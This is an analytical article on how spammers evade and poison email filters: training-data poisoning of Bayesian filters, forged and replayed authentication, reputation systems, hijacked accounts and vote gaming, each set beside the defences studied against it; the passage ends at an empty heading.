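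Published figures for smaller attacks differ. Nelson and colleagues reported that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time when the attacker used 100 messages and guessed half the target's words. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gave nearly 100% for an attack of the same size. The lower figure may count only targets that the filter marked as spam, and the higher one may also include those it marked "unsure". Later experiments by Barreno and colleagues fit that explanation. They again used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with 1% of the training mail coming from the attacker.

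| Words guessed | Target delivered | Target marked unsure | Target marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows only some of the words in the target message can usually get it marked "unsure". Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, but others leave them in the inbox, where the attack achieves nothing. To get the message reliably into the spam folder, the attacker has to know most of what it contains.

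### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI trains two small trial filters, one with the message and one without, and compares them on other, already labelled mail. If the message makes the trial filter noticeably worse, the real filter doesn't train on it.

The trial filters have to be small, because one message in 10,000 would change the results too little to measure. In the first test, each trial filter trained on only 20 messages, half of them spam, so adding a single dictionary message made it one-eleventh of the spam. The researchers compared the filters on 50 other messages and averaged the results over five random samples. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary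 spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a cutoff between the two numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

In the larger experiment by Barreno and colleagues, RONI again rejected every dictionary message. The filter then delivered 95% of ham and caught 87% of spam, whichever word list the attacker used. Without an attack or a defence, it delivered 97% of ham and caught 80% of spam. RONI also rejected about 3% of the ordinary training mail, and the filter caught more spam when trained without that mail. Barreno and colleagues suspected that training on some non-attack messages makes a filter less accurate.

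RONI was much less effective against focused attacks. It rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. When the attacker had guessed half the words, the share of targets that reached the inbox rose from 6% to 19%.

RONI can miss focused attacks because it looks for damage in mail that has already arrived. A dictionary message changes the scores of so many words that the filter is bound to misclassify some old messages. A focused attack changes the scores of the words in one future message, and the old mail may hardly mention the rival company or its products. Testing on more old mail wouldn't help much unless some of it resembled the target. Nelson and colleagues left the defence against focused attacks as an open problem.

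RONI also made training about 100 times slower in the experiments, although the researchers hadn't tried to make it efficient. It might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam if they looked more like the recipient's ham than like older spam. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about RONI and kept each message just harmless enough to pass.

### Moving the thresholds

The second defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and changes the thresholds at which the filter labels a message ham or spam. If an attack raised every message's score, spam would still score higher than ham, so new thresholds could separate the two again.

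To find them, the filter trains on half of its labelled mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, it computes

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)

g is the share of the messages on the wrong side of t that are spam. It is close to 0 when t is low and close to 1 when t is high. Nelson and colleagues set the ham threshold where g is 5% and the spam threshold where g is 95%, and also tried 10% and 90%. Messages that score between the two thresholds are "unsure".

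At every strength of attack, the filter never marked ham as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all of the spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training mail.

An attack raises the scores of ham more than those of spam, because most spam already scores close to 1. In the later experiment with the Usenet words, 99% of spam scored above the usual threshold of 0.9, but so did 24% of ham. Raising the threshold enough to spare that ham puts most spam below it too. The recipient then no longer loses messages to the spam folder, but has to look for them among unsure mail that contains nearly all the spam, which is not much better than having no filter.

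### Did anyone use these attacks?

The SpamBayes developers had discussed poisoning in 2003 and weren't worried. Stone (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, called random words completely ineffective as poison because the filter ignores words it doesn't recognise. That is true when the filter scores the message, but once it has trained on the message, it recognises those words and counts them against any later ham that uses them. In the same discussion, Coe (2003) quotes Peters, who could see serious harm only if a user trained on such spam as ham, and who thought anyone who did that had only themselves to blame. Neither Stone nor Peters considered the harm that spam with a huge vocabulary could do even when users correctly labelled it as spam.

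When the Berkeley paper came out, Justin Mason, who had worked on the 2004 experiment with Stern, told the SpamBayes mailing list about it. In his post, *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) said he thought the new attack was very similar to the one in the 2004 experiment, and that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He wondered how big the messages had to be, suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learned from each message, and thought RONI might be worth adding anyway. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he trained a filter by hand.

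*Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004) quotes the SpamBayes developer Anthony Baxter, who estimated that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random words. Delio gave poisoning as one purpose, but the words had other uses. Steve Linford of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus called them "hash busters" because they made each copy of a spam different, which defeated filters that compared incoming mail with fingerprints of known spam. Baxter and Linford both said that such tricks rarely got past a well-trained Bayesian filter.

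Some spam contained only innocent text, without even a link, which looks more like deliberate poisoning. *All About Spam*, by the mail provider Pobox, suggested that the senders might be checking which addresses existed or trying to spoil Bayesian filters. It said random content had "certainly degraded" the filters' accuracy, but it gave no figures and didn't distinguish spam that got past a filter from spam that changed what a filter had learned.

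Other people who ran filters saw no such effect. *Random Word Spam* (Skoll, 2004) said that a well-designed filter regularly deletes words it seldom sees, and that the padding was so odd that any words that recurred helped Skoll's filter recognise spam. That April, members of a mailing list for network operators argued about the same thing. Py insisted that spam with dictionary words got through more often. Paul Jakma answered that common words would drift toward a score of 0.5 as more spammers used them, and that a good filter would then ignore them. Jakma was only partly right, because a word's score can rise past 0.5 if the word becomes more common in spam than in ham.

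The rule of thumb shows why ordinary padding fell short of that. Suppose half of all spam contains 100 words drawn at random from a dictionary of 100,000. Each word then appears in only one spam in 2,000, so the padding can turn a ham-like word into evidence of spam only if the word appears in an even smaller share of ham. Stern and colleagues drew about the same number of words from a list of 1,000 and padded every spam, which put each word in about a tenth of them. In real spam, each random word appeared too rarely to have much effect on the filter's training, even though the padding looked like an attack on it.

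In 2010 Barreno and colleagues still described spammers' known attacks as attempts to get past a trained filter by disguising words or adding innocent ones. A dictionary attack would have given the spammer who sent the enormous messages little in return, because if people turned their filters off, every other spammer would benefit without doing any of the work. Barreno also thought the effect on SpamAssassin as a whole might be small, since it didn't rely on word scores alone.

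The lack of reports suggests that dictionary attacks were uncommon, because a mail administrator could hardly overlook a hundred messages the length of novels. It is much weaker evidence that focused attacks were uncommon, because their messages can be short, look like any other junk, and may go to a single organisation. If a focused attack succeeds, the recipient doesn't know that a message is missing, and the sender may assume that the bid was read and rejected.

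## Judging the sender instead of the text

Disguised spellings, innocent padding and poisoned training mail all work because a spammer can write any words at all for next to nothing. Mail providers therefore began to rely more on things that a spammer has to pay for. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Changing the words of a message costs almost nothing.
2. Sending computers, domain names and working links cost money.
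3. A filter that judges mail by those things therefore makes evasion expensive.

The claim about words is mostly right. Synonyms can spoil a sales pitch, but padding and respelling take little effort and do it little harm. The rest of the argument is weaker, because prices can fall and the conclusion follows only if the filter can identify a message's real sender and spammers can't use other people's resources.

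### Lists of bad addresses

Every computer that delivers mail has an IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. Mail administrators began sharing blocklists, lists of addresses that had sent spam. Spamhaus runs the best-known ones. A receiving server can check the list as soon as a computer connects and refuse the mail without reading it.

*Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) describes what followed. Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, writes that blocklists worked better than word patterns because each listing left the spammer worse off. A word pattern once made Gmail throw away an Italian woman's mail because her name, Olivia Gradina, contains "via Gra". But blocklists also caused bitter disputes, because whoever ran a list decided whose mail counted as spam, and many bulk senders didn't think they were spamming.

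Botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, made it easy for spammers to get new IP addresses. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier measurements in which about 10% of the addresses sending spam on any given day were new. As much as 20% of the spam arriving at mailboxes set up to catch it came from addresses that weren't on any blocklist.

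The list operators responded by mapping which addresses belonged to home internet connections. A home computer has little reason to deliver mail directly, so a receiver can refuse all mail that comes straight from one. Hearn says botnets produced enormous amounts of spam, but that it was the easiest kind to filter. The method ignores how a sender behaves, so it also blocks people who run legitimate mail servers at home.

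Judging senders by their addresses also depends on addresses being scarce. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has vastly more of them. Cloudmark warned that this would make every spammer an unknown sender again, according to MailChannels, an email company.

### Checking a sender's name

Domain names are more stable than IP addresses, but email's original design let anyone write any domain in the From line. *Slicing Spam with Occam's Razor* (Fleizach, Voelker and Savage, 2007) describes the vast majority of spam as coming from botnets under forged From addresses. If anyone can use a domain, its owner can be unfairly penalized for other people's spam, and a good score is no evidence that a message is legitimate.

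Three standards let a receiver check a message's sender. Suppose a pharmacy that owns pharmacy.example sends "Cheap pills, order today" to a customer at Gmail. The message has two sender addresses, both ending in pharmacy.example. The customer sees the one in the From line. The other is on the "envelope", the delivery instructions that one mail server gives another, and it tells the receiver where to return undeliverable mail.

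- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks the computer. The pharmacy publishes a list of the IP addresses allowed to send its mail in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. Gmail looks up the envelope domain and checks that the connecting computer is on its list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the contents. The pharmacy's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the body and some of the header, and attaches it along with the name of the signing domain. Gmail fetches the matching public key from the DNS and confirms that nobody has altered the signed parts.
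- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks the From line. The message passes if SPF or DKIM has succeeded for the domain that the customer sees there. The pharmacy also publishes what it would like receivers to do with messages that fail: nothing, quarantine them or reject them.

DMARC is necessary because SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain that the recipient never sees. The table shows what happens to the same advertisement when it arrives in different ways.

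| How the message reaches Gmail | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's server sends it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A bot forges both addresses | Fails | No signature | Fails |
| A forger copies only the From line and uses another domain for the rest | Passes for the forger's domain | Passes for the forger's domain | Fails |
| The customer's old university address forwards it | Fails, or passes only for the university | Passes | Passes |
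| A mailing list adds a footer and sends it on | Fails, or passes only for the list | Fails | Fails |
| A spammer sends it from the newly bought cheap-pills.example | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Two of the rows involve problems for honest users. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) notes that forwarding almost always breaks SPF, and that mailing list changes nearly always break existing DKIM signatures.

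The last row is difficult for the filter because passing all three checks shows only that a domain's owner authorised the message, and that owner may be a spammer. SPF's designers knew this. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, Wong included a chapter for spammers with headings such as "Publish SPF and sign with DomainKeys" (the forerunner of DKIM) and "Buy your own domains".

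Many spammers were authenticating their mail by 2006, when Gmail could authenticate about 74% of legitimate messages and about 40% of spam. In a naive Bayes filter, a token with those frequencies would have a weight of log (0.40 / 0.74), or −0.6. Authentication was therefore slightly weaker evidence that a message was legitimate than the word "today" in the pills message. Its main use was to tie a message to a name that nobody else could easily use, so that the filter could keep a record of the mail sent under that name.

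### Gmail's reputation score

The first version of Gmail ran SpamAssassin, but Google soon found it inadequate and built its own filter. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how that filter scored sending domains. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarises the method and is the source of the authentication figures above. The filter first identified the sending domain using SPF or DomainKeys. If the domain had published no SPF record, the filter used the sending computer's address to estimate whether that computer belonged to the domain.

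The domain then got a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of its mail that had been judged not to be spam. The filter treated new mail from the domain as spam if the score was below a threshold of, say, 5, and as legitimate if it was above about 80. Only mail from domains in between went to a statistical filter that looked at the message itself.

Taylor found that spam domains scored around 0 and most good ones between 90 and 100, with few in between. Buchheit (2007), the creator of Gmail, quotes this finding in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, which argues against internet providers' plans to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. eBay had earned a score of 98.2, high enough for automatic delivery, just by sending mail that people wanted.

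The score is a moving average, so recent mail counts for more than old mail. In a simple version with invented weights, each update would be

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × percentage of new mail judged good

If a domain with a score of 95 starts sending only spam, its score drops to 85.5 after one update and 77 after two, and its mail is no longer delivered automatically. The score takes 28 updates to fall below 5, and until then the statistical filter has to classify the domain's mail.

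The average combined users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam" with the filter's own past verdicts. The clicks had much more weight, since a filter that learned only from its own verdicts could never detect its mistakes. Taylor thought senders with scores near zero deserved them, because users who disagreed would have clicked "Not spam". This assumes that people look in their spam folders, and Graham had noticed that they stop looking as filters improve.

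Hearn thought the method's great advantage was political, because letting users decide what counted as spam ended the arguments with bulk senders. It also gave spammers a reason to corrupt the votes, and they opened free accounts to vote that their own mail was not spam.

Google later extended the scores to other features of a message, such as the domains in its links, and let the scores affect one another. Suppose a spammer sends the pills advertisement from a thousand fresh bots under a new domain but keeps an old link that already has a bad score. The filter blocks the mail and also lowers the scores of the thousand addresses and the new domain. If the spammer then buys a new link but reuses the bots, the bots' bad scores lower the new link's score. To escape the bad scores, the spammer has to replace every feature at once, including those that nobody outside Google knows about. Hearn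 says that a spammer who fails to vary one tiny detail could lose every link and address in the campaign.

This is the best support for the argument that filters are harder to evade when they judge things that are hard to change. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer looked for the set of changes that would get a message through with the least effort. When scores spread, no easy set exists, because anything the spammer leaves unchanged reveals that the rest comes from the same source.

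### Judging how a computer sends

A reputation score is based on a sender's history, which a new bot doesn't have. Hao and colleagues tried to judge senders by how they sent mail, without reading it. They used two weeks of records from October and November 2007 from the security company McAfee. One McAfee server handled reports of about 25 million messages a day from 1.3 million addresses.

About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam. Spam tended to come from addresses close to many others that were sending mail, as happens when a botnet has infected many neighbouring computers. Legitimate mail peaked in the morning and fell off after work, while spam rose as people switched on their infected computers and dropped after about 9 p.m. Of the addresses sending spam, 90% had none of four common mail and web ports open, compared with 55% of legitimate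 ones, although the researchers checked the ports about a year after the mail arrived.

The most useful clue was the network the address belonged to, such as a particular internet provider's. Twenty networks held 42% of the spamming addresses. The researchers combined thirteen features in a classifier called SNARE and set it to catch 70% of spam, about as much as the blocklists of the time. The table shows how much legitimate mail it misclassified at that setting.

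| Information used | Legitimate mail marked as spam |
|---|---|
| The sender's network only | 0.76% |
| Everything available from the first packet of data | 0.44% |
| Also the message's length and number of recipients | 0.29% |
| Also the sender's previous 24 hours | 0.20% |
| All of these, for addresses not in the training data | 5.2% |

Exempting the 50 networks with the most misclassified legitimate mail reduced the false positive rate from 0.20% to 0.14%. These rates are probably too favourable, because the labels came from McAfee's own scoring system and the test included only messages that system had classified with high confidence.

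SNARE marked about one in nineteen legitimate messages from new addresses as spam, 26 times its overall false positive rate. It could catch new spammers, but partly because it was more likely to mark mail from any new address as spam.

The researchers admitted that spammers could evade every feature but expected that evading all of them would make a botnet less useful. For instance, a spammer could have each bot write only to people nearby, but then a worldwide botnet couldn't concentrate on one country. Addresses that sent both spam and ordinary mail were a harder problem for SNARE. Large providers had told the researchers that spam from webmail accounts was one of the biggest emerging threats.

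### Borrowed reputations

A spammer can reword an advertisement, but it still has to give customers a way to reach the shop. The fight over spam therefore came to center on links, and Hearn describes how it developed.

Spammers began with ordinary links, and filters blocked any message that contained a known bad one. Spammers then broke up the links and asked readers to put them back together, but many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell. Next, spammers bought random domain names in bulk. Names ending in .com were expensive, but some other endings were cheap or free. Filters began to treat whole endings, such as .cc, as signs of spam, and the companies selling the names started to crack down.

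The argument about costs had held up fairly well until spammers stopped buying reputations and began borrowing them. They opened free blogs on Blogspot and LiveJournal, or hid their links behind URL shorteners. These domains had good scores because honest people used them, so a filter that blocked them would have blocked those people too. Hacking small websites worked less well because a site that seldom appears in legitimate mail has little reputation to exploit.

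A filter for incoming mail can't do much about this, but the company hosting the blog can. Google connected its spam filter to its hosting services so that a page disappeared automatically when its score fell. The first versions were too slow, so Hearn built a faster one.

Spammers also borrowed sending addresses through webmail. Gmail left the user's IP address out of outgoing messages, so the receiving server got only Google's, and blocking Google was impractical for most filters. Buchheit's decision to omit the address protected users' privacy, but Hearn says it also made Gmail the world's biggest anonymous remailer. From about 2006 to 2010, the team spent much of its effort stopping spammers from opening accounts in bulk, which drove up the price of a Gmail account.

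### Hijacked accounts

Around the middle of 2010, as new accounts became harder to get, some spammers began breaking into existing ones. They used stolen passwords on a large scale and wrote to each victim's contacts. Gmail relied heavily on the rule that friends don't spam each other, and Hearn believed every other good filter did too. He says the hijackings broke that rule completely. Wong's chapter for spammers had included the heading "Zombies should spam only their friends and family".

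A hijacked account passes every check on the sender because it has a long record of good mail, the right domain and a valid signature, and the recipient may have written to it recently. The spammer pays only for a stolen password, and the spam damages the account owner's reputation instead of the spammer's.

Google responded by checking logins. Hearn led the team that worked on the problem for about two and a half years and declared success in early 2013. Google said it had cut the number of compromised accounts by 99.7% since 2011, using a risk analysis with more than 120 variables.

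Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) gives this claim some outside support. It reports how much spam appeared over eight months in streams of otherwise legitimate mail that the organisation collected to test filters. Most of this spam came from hijacked accounts.

| Provider | Share of messages that were spam |
|---|---|
| Yahoo | About 1 in 115 |
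| Hotmail | About 1 in 325 |
| Gmail | Fewer than 1 in 4,800 |

Gmail was doing far better than its rivals in the comparison, but the comparison includes no figures from 2011, so it can't be used to confirm a 99.7% fall.

### Replaying signed mail

DKIM gave spammers another way to borrow a reputation. Chuang and colleagues, including engineers from Google and the mail provider Fastmail, describe how it works. The spammer opens or takes over an account at a provider with a high reputation and sends one spam message to a mailbox the spammer also controls. The provider signs the message, as it does all outgoing mail. The spammer then sends the signed copy from other computers to thousands or millions of people.

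The signature remains valid because it covers the message's contents but not the envelope, which holds the recipients' addresses. Gmail's checks give the same results as for the message forwarded from the university address. SPF may fail, but DKIM and DMARC pass. The trick also gets around the provider's limit on how many messages an account can send, since the account sent only one.

The designers of DKIM considered replay only a hypothetical concern. *New Authentication Protocol* (Jones, 2024) reports that it had been increasing since late 2021 and caused trouble for large mailbox operators. When a receiver finally reacts, it lowers the score of the domain that signed the message, so the honest provider's other mail starts going to spam folders.

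Each simple remedy has a drawback. If the signature covered the recipient's address, a replayed copy would fail verification, but so would a legitimately forwarded one. A receiver could count copies of the same signature, but messages from mailing lists also arrive in many copies. Signatures could expire sooner, but spammers send their copies quickly.

A proposed successor, DKIM2, would have every server that handles a message add its own signature, recording the addresses on the envelope at that step. A spammer who replayed a message would then have to sign as one of its handlers, and receivers could hold the spammer's domain responsible. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) is the latest draft, published on November 1, 2026. DKIM2 is not yet a standard, and adoption may be slow. In 2023 Chuang, Gondwana and their colleagues wrote that the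 time needed for every mail server to support such a scheme was "essentially infinite".

### Rules for bulk senders

For years, large providers couldn't require authentication because too many legitimate senders didn't use it. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records for only 56.5% of 12 million domains. Mandates raise adoption much faster. When the US government ordered federal agencies to adopt DMARC in 2017, the share using it rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

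Google and Yahoo applied a similar policy to the rest of the world in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* list the requirements for mail to personal Gmail accounts.

| Requirement | All senders | Senders of 5,000 or more a day |
|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | Either one | Both |
| DMARC record | No | Yes, but it may ask receivers to do nothing |
| From line matches the SPF or DKIM domain | No | Yes |
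| Spam reports from users | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% |
| One-click unsubscribing | No | Yes, for marketing |

Google enforced the rules gradually. It first returned temporary errors for a small share of the offending mail, then started rejecting some of it in April 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com on May 5, 2025, also for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft's decision to reject failing messages instead of putting them in the junk folder, where neither sender nor recipient would know why they were there. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the rules were the same as in 2024, but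 the penalties were harsher. DMARC had become a standards-track internet protocol that May.

The rules changed what senders do. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for 2024, when Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. But Valimail sells authentication services, and none of these figures measures spam. A spammer with a new domain can set up all three standards, as Wong advised. The rules mostly reduce the number of unidentified senders. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google justified them by saying that attackers could hide among bulk senders who hadn't set up their systems properly.

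It is also unclear how much wanted mail gets lost. Alaa, in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*, cites data from the email company Validity showing that the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. Gmail may be filtering out more wanted mail by mistake, or correctly filtering out more unwanted marketing.

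### The cost to small senders

Unlike a company that sends millions of messages, a small sender usually can't employ somebody to look after its reputation, and several features of the system put it at a disadvantage.

Small senders often share an IP address with other customers of the same mail service. Google warns that each customer's behaviour affects the reputation of everyone using the address, and that they all have to stop sending when it reaches its limit. New senders must start with a low volume and increase it slowly, because a sudden jump looks like a spam run. Each complaint also raises a small sender's complaint rate more. A club that writes to 300 Gmail users exceeds 0.3% with one complaint, while a bulk sender with 5,000 messages a day reaches that rate at 15.

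A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages in one day, even once, permanently counts as a bulk sender. Direct Message News' *Getting spoofed can count toward your bulk-sender threshold* (2026) reports that forged messages count toward the total, so a spammer could push a small domain over the limit by forging mail from it.

The rules also block mail from people who have never heard of them. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email delivery, 37% of senders didn't know about the 2024 requirements. In March 2026, kho_dxc, a contractor for a public service that sends 20,000 to 25,000 notices a day, asked for help on Microsoft's forum after many notices bounced (*Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*, 2026). The messages had passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. Andy1860, a business owner, reported in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) that Outlook.com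 was blocking messages that had passed all three checks. Another user suggested that the From line might not match the authenticated domain.

Recipients can lose mail because of rules aimed at senders. A commenter on Microsoft's announcement had used a personal address for more than twenty years, with a service that forwarded its mail to Outlook.com. The commenter bought event tickets and needed to click a link in a verification email to open them, but the email never arrived. The commenter blamed the new rules but couldn't check, because bounce messages go to the sender.

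Senders now have less information about their reputations as well. In 2007 Buchheit hoped that Google would eventually publish its reputation scores. Google later let senders look up their own scores, but Mailgun's *How to Troubleshoot Gmail Deliverability With No Reputation Score* reported in August 2026 that Google had stopped showing them.

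## False votes from users' accounts

Gmail's reputation score depended heavily on users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam", and spammers can open accounts and click too. *Vote gaming* means using accounts one controls to report spam as "not spam", or wanted mail as spam. It is a form of poisoning in which the attacker also controls the label, which the attackers in Nelson and colleagues' experiments did not. A spammer can therefore teach the filter that "Cheap pills, order today" is legitimate mail without changing its wording.

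### Why "not spam" votes carry weight

A user normally votes "not spam" only after finding a wanted message in the spam folder. Such votes are rare, because a good filter puts few wanted messages there and few people look. Hearn says most evidence in a sender's favour is implicit and comes from users leaving messages in the inbox without reporting them. The lack of a report means very little for a message in the spam folder, since the recipient may never have seen it. An explicit vote is almost the only sign that the filter has made a mistake there. The provider has to take these votes seriously, so an attacker doesn't need many of them.

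In four months of Yahoo Mail data from 2009, 63% of all "not spam" votes came from users who never cast a "spam" vote. Rao and Reiley call this suspicious and credit the finding to colleagues at Yahoo in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), as quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post of the same name (2012). Some of these voters may have been honest people who deleted spam without reporting it and occasionally marked a legitimate message "not spam", but it would be odd if such people cast nearly two-thirds of the votes. The figure doesn't measure fraud exactly, since it includes any such honest voters and excludes fraudulent accounts that reported some spam, which a careful attacker could have them do as cover.

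### What the votes are worth

Suppose a sender's score is simply the percentage of votes that say "not spam", leaving out the moving average and the filter's own verdicts that Gmail also used. With S "spam" votes, N honest "not spam" votes, and F false ones that each count with weight w,

score = 100 × (N + wF) / (S + N + wF)

A sender with 900 "spam" votes and 100 "not spam" votes scores 10. If the spammer adds 2,100 false "not spam" votes at full weight, the score rises to 71. The table shows the effect of the same 2,100 votes under different rules.

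| How the provider counts the votes | Where the votes come from | Effective false votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts fully | Any accounts | 2,100 | 71 |
| One vote per account for each sender | 70 accounts, 30 votes each | 70 | 16 |
| An account's second vote counts 1/2, its third 1/3, and so on | 70 accounts, 30 votes each | 280 | 30 |
| One vote per account for each sender | 2,100 accounts | 2,100 | 71 |
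| Votes from untrusted accounts count a tenth | 2,100 untrusted accounts | 210 | 26 |

A cap is very effective against a few busy accounts but useless when the false votes are spread across many quiet ones. A trust weight works in both cases, provided the filter can identify the untrustworthy accounts. But if the filter gives votes from new accounts a tenth of the usual weight, it also discounts new users' genuine corrections.

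Even a score of 71 wouldn't have guaranteed delivery under the rule Taylor described, in which mail went straight to the inbox only if it scored above about 80. Reaching 80 takes four "not spam" votes for every "spam" vote, or 3,500 false votes here. Each new mailing brings new complaints, so the spammer has to keep voting.

Votes were still cheap. In 2014 Hearn found a Russian shop selling Hotmail accounts at $10 per thousand. Gmail accounts cost about $100 per thousand, up from $25 when his team began working on the problem. The spammer would have paid $21 for 2,100 Hotmail accounts or about $210 for as many Gmail accounts. If each vote counted only a tenth as much, the spammer would have needed 21,000 accounts to reach 71, costing $210 for Hotmail or about $2,100 for Gmail. The spammer could reuse the accounts for other campaigns until the provider closed them, but also had to send real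 spam to every one, which Hearn counts as a further burden.

Hearn thought it would be hard to push the price of a Gmail account much higher. Large websites let people whose accounts look suspicious verify them with a phone number, and once accounts sell for about $100 per thousand, sellers can profit by buying SIM cards in bulk.

### Finding the accounts

A single "not spam" vote from an ordinary-looking account gives a provider almost no evidence that the vote is false, but a group of accounts that behave too much alike is easier to spot. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) looked for such groups in two months of Hotmail records, from June 2007 and January 2008, covering more than 500 million users. Its aim was to find accounts that sent spam, but a spammer can use the same accounts to vote.

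They first looked for sudden jumps in the number of accounts opened from one IP address, because even a shared address normally produces new accounts at a fairly steady rate. This step caught 21.2 million accounts.

To find accounts that spammers had opened more slowly, the researchers compared logins. On an average day there were about 50 times as many spam accounts as infected computers using them, so many accounts had to log in from the same computer. Infected computers also came and went, so spammers had to move accounts between them. Two accounts run by the same spammer therefore tended to share addresses on several networks, which strangers' accounts rarely do. The researchers linked any two accounts that had shared addresses on at least two networks.

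Random graph theory explains why the spammers' accounts stand out. If any two of n accounts have a probability p of being linked, each account has about n × p links on average. The accounts form only tiny clusters while that average is below 1, but once it rises above 1, a giant cluster suddenly appears that contains a sizeable share of them. For 10,000 accounts, the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance that any two are linked, and honest users stay well below it.

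Some honest people also form clusters, for instance by travelling with their phones. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept a cluster only if at least 80% of its accounts sent more than three emails a day. Fewer than 10% of all Hotmail accounts sent that many. Together the two steps identified over 26 million accounts.

The researchers had no list of innocent accounts, so they estimated the false positive rate from usernames. In nearly every group, the usernames followed a template that produced names like "w9168d4dc8c5c25f9", and only 0.44% of accounts didn't fit their group's template. A second estimate, based on how many accounts predated the attacks, was 0.13%.

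Spammers could evade the system by sending less mail from each account or by tying each account to one network. Zhao and colleagues expected either change to limit the amount of spam sent. But that limit wouldn't deter a spammer who uses an account only to vote. Such an account needn't send any mail, so it would pass the rule about three emails a day.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) introduced the term "vote gaming" and studied the voters directly, using four months of votes from a large webmail provider (possibly the same Yahoo data). Bots had taken over many users' accounts and were voting "not spam" on the spam that arrived there, which let the sending addresses stay in use for longer. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) lists the attack with two other ways of getting around address reputations: checking which addresses are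 on blocklists, and sending from hijacked blocks of addresses.

The researchers' clustering method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that it was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which were designed to find accounts that sent spam. Voting accounts are hard to disguise as unrelated, because many of them must vote for the same sender to change its score.

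If each of those 1.1 million accounts had cast one vote, there would have been more than 500 times as many votes as in the worked example. Many of the accounts presumably had long, innocent histories because they belonged to real people, so distrusting only new accounts wouldn't have stopped them. The error rate was low, but 0.17% of 100 million honest users is still 170,000 people who could be affected.

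### The attempts on Gmail

In 2018 Bursztein, a researcher at Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

He didn't say how many votes or accounts the spammers used, how Google noticed, or, most importantly, whether any of the attempts worked. The spammers may have tried again because the first attempt succeeded, or because it failed and they wanted to try something else. Either way, well-organised spammers evidently thought the votes were worth the effort.

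Companies began openly selling a milder version of this, known as "warm-up" services. These build a good record for a new email account before its owner starts writing to strangers, usually to sell them something. GMass, a company that ran one, explains that such tools send mail from the customer's account to other accounts in a network, where they open it, answer some of it and mark it "not spam". The account owners take part willingly and the messages are filler rather than advertisements, but the filter still learns from "not spam" votes that no reader cast.

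GMass had more than 80,000 accounts in its network at any given time. Google told the company to close the network or lose access to the interface through which outside programs use Gmail, and GMass shut the network down on January 31, 2023. GMass admitted that warm-up systems strained Google's systems "in service of fooling their systems". Saleshandy's *We are shutting down our email warm-up services for Google accounts* describes a similar notice. A rival, lemwarm, had already switched to IMAP, a general standard for reading mailboxes, in August 2022, and it used its competitors' closures in advertising to attract their customers.

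Google hasn't been entirely consistent about this. The Gmail policies that Google (2025) updated in November 2025 forbid automating Gmail in ways that mislead users, yet Google's marketplace has carried a listing for WarmInbox, a tool advertised to "mimic natural email behavior". Mailgun argues, plausibly but without offering measurements, that warm-up tends to backfire because the artificial traffic looks nothing like the customer's real campaigns and providers keep recalculating reputations.

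### False complaints

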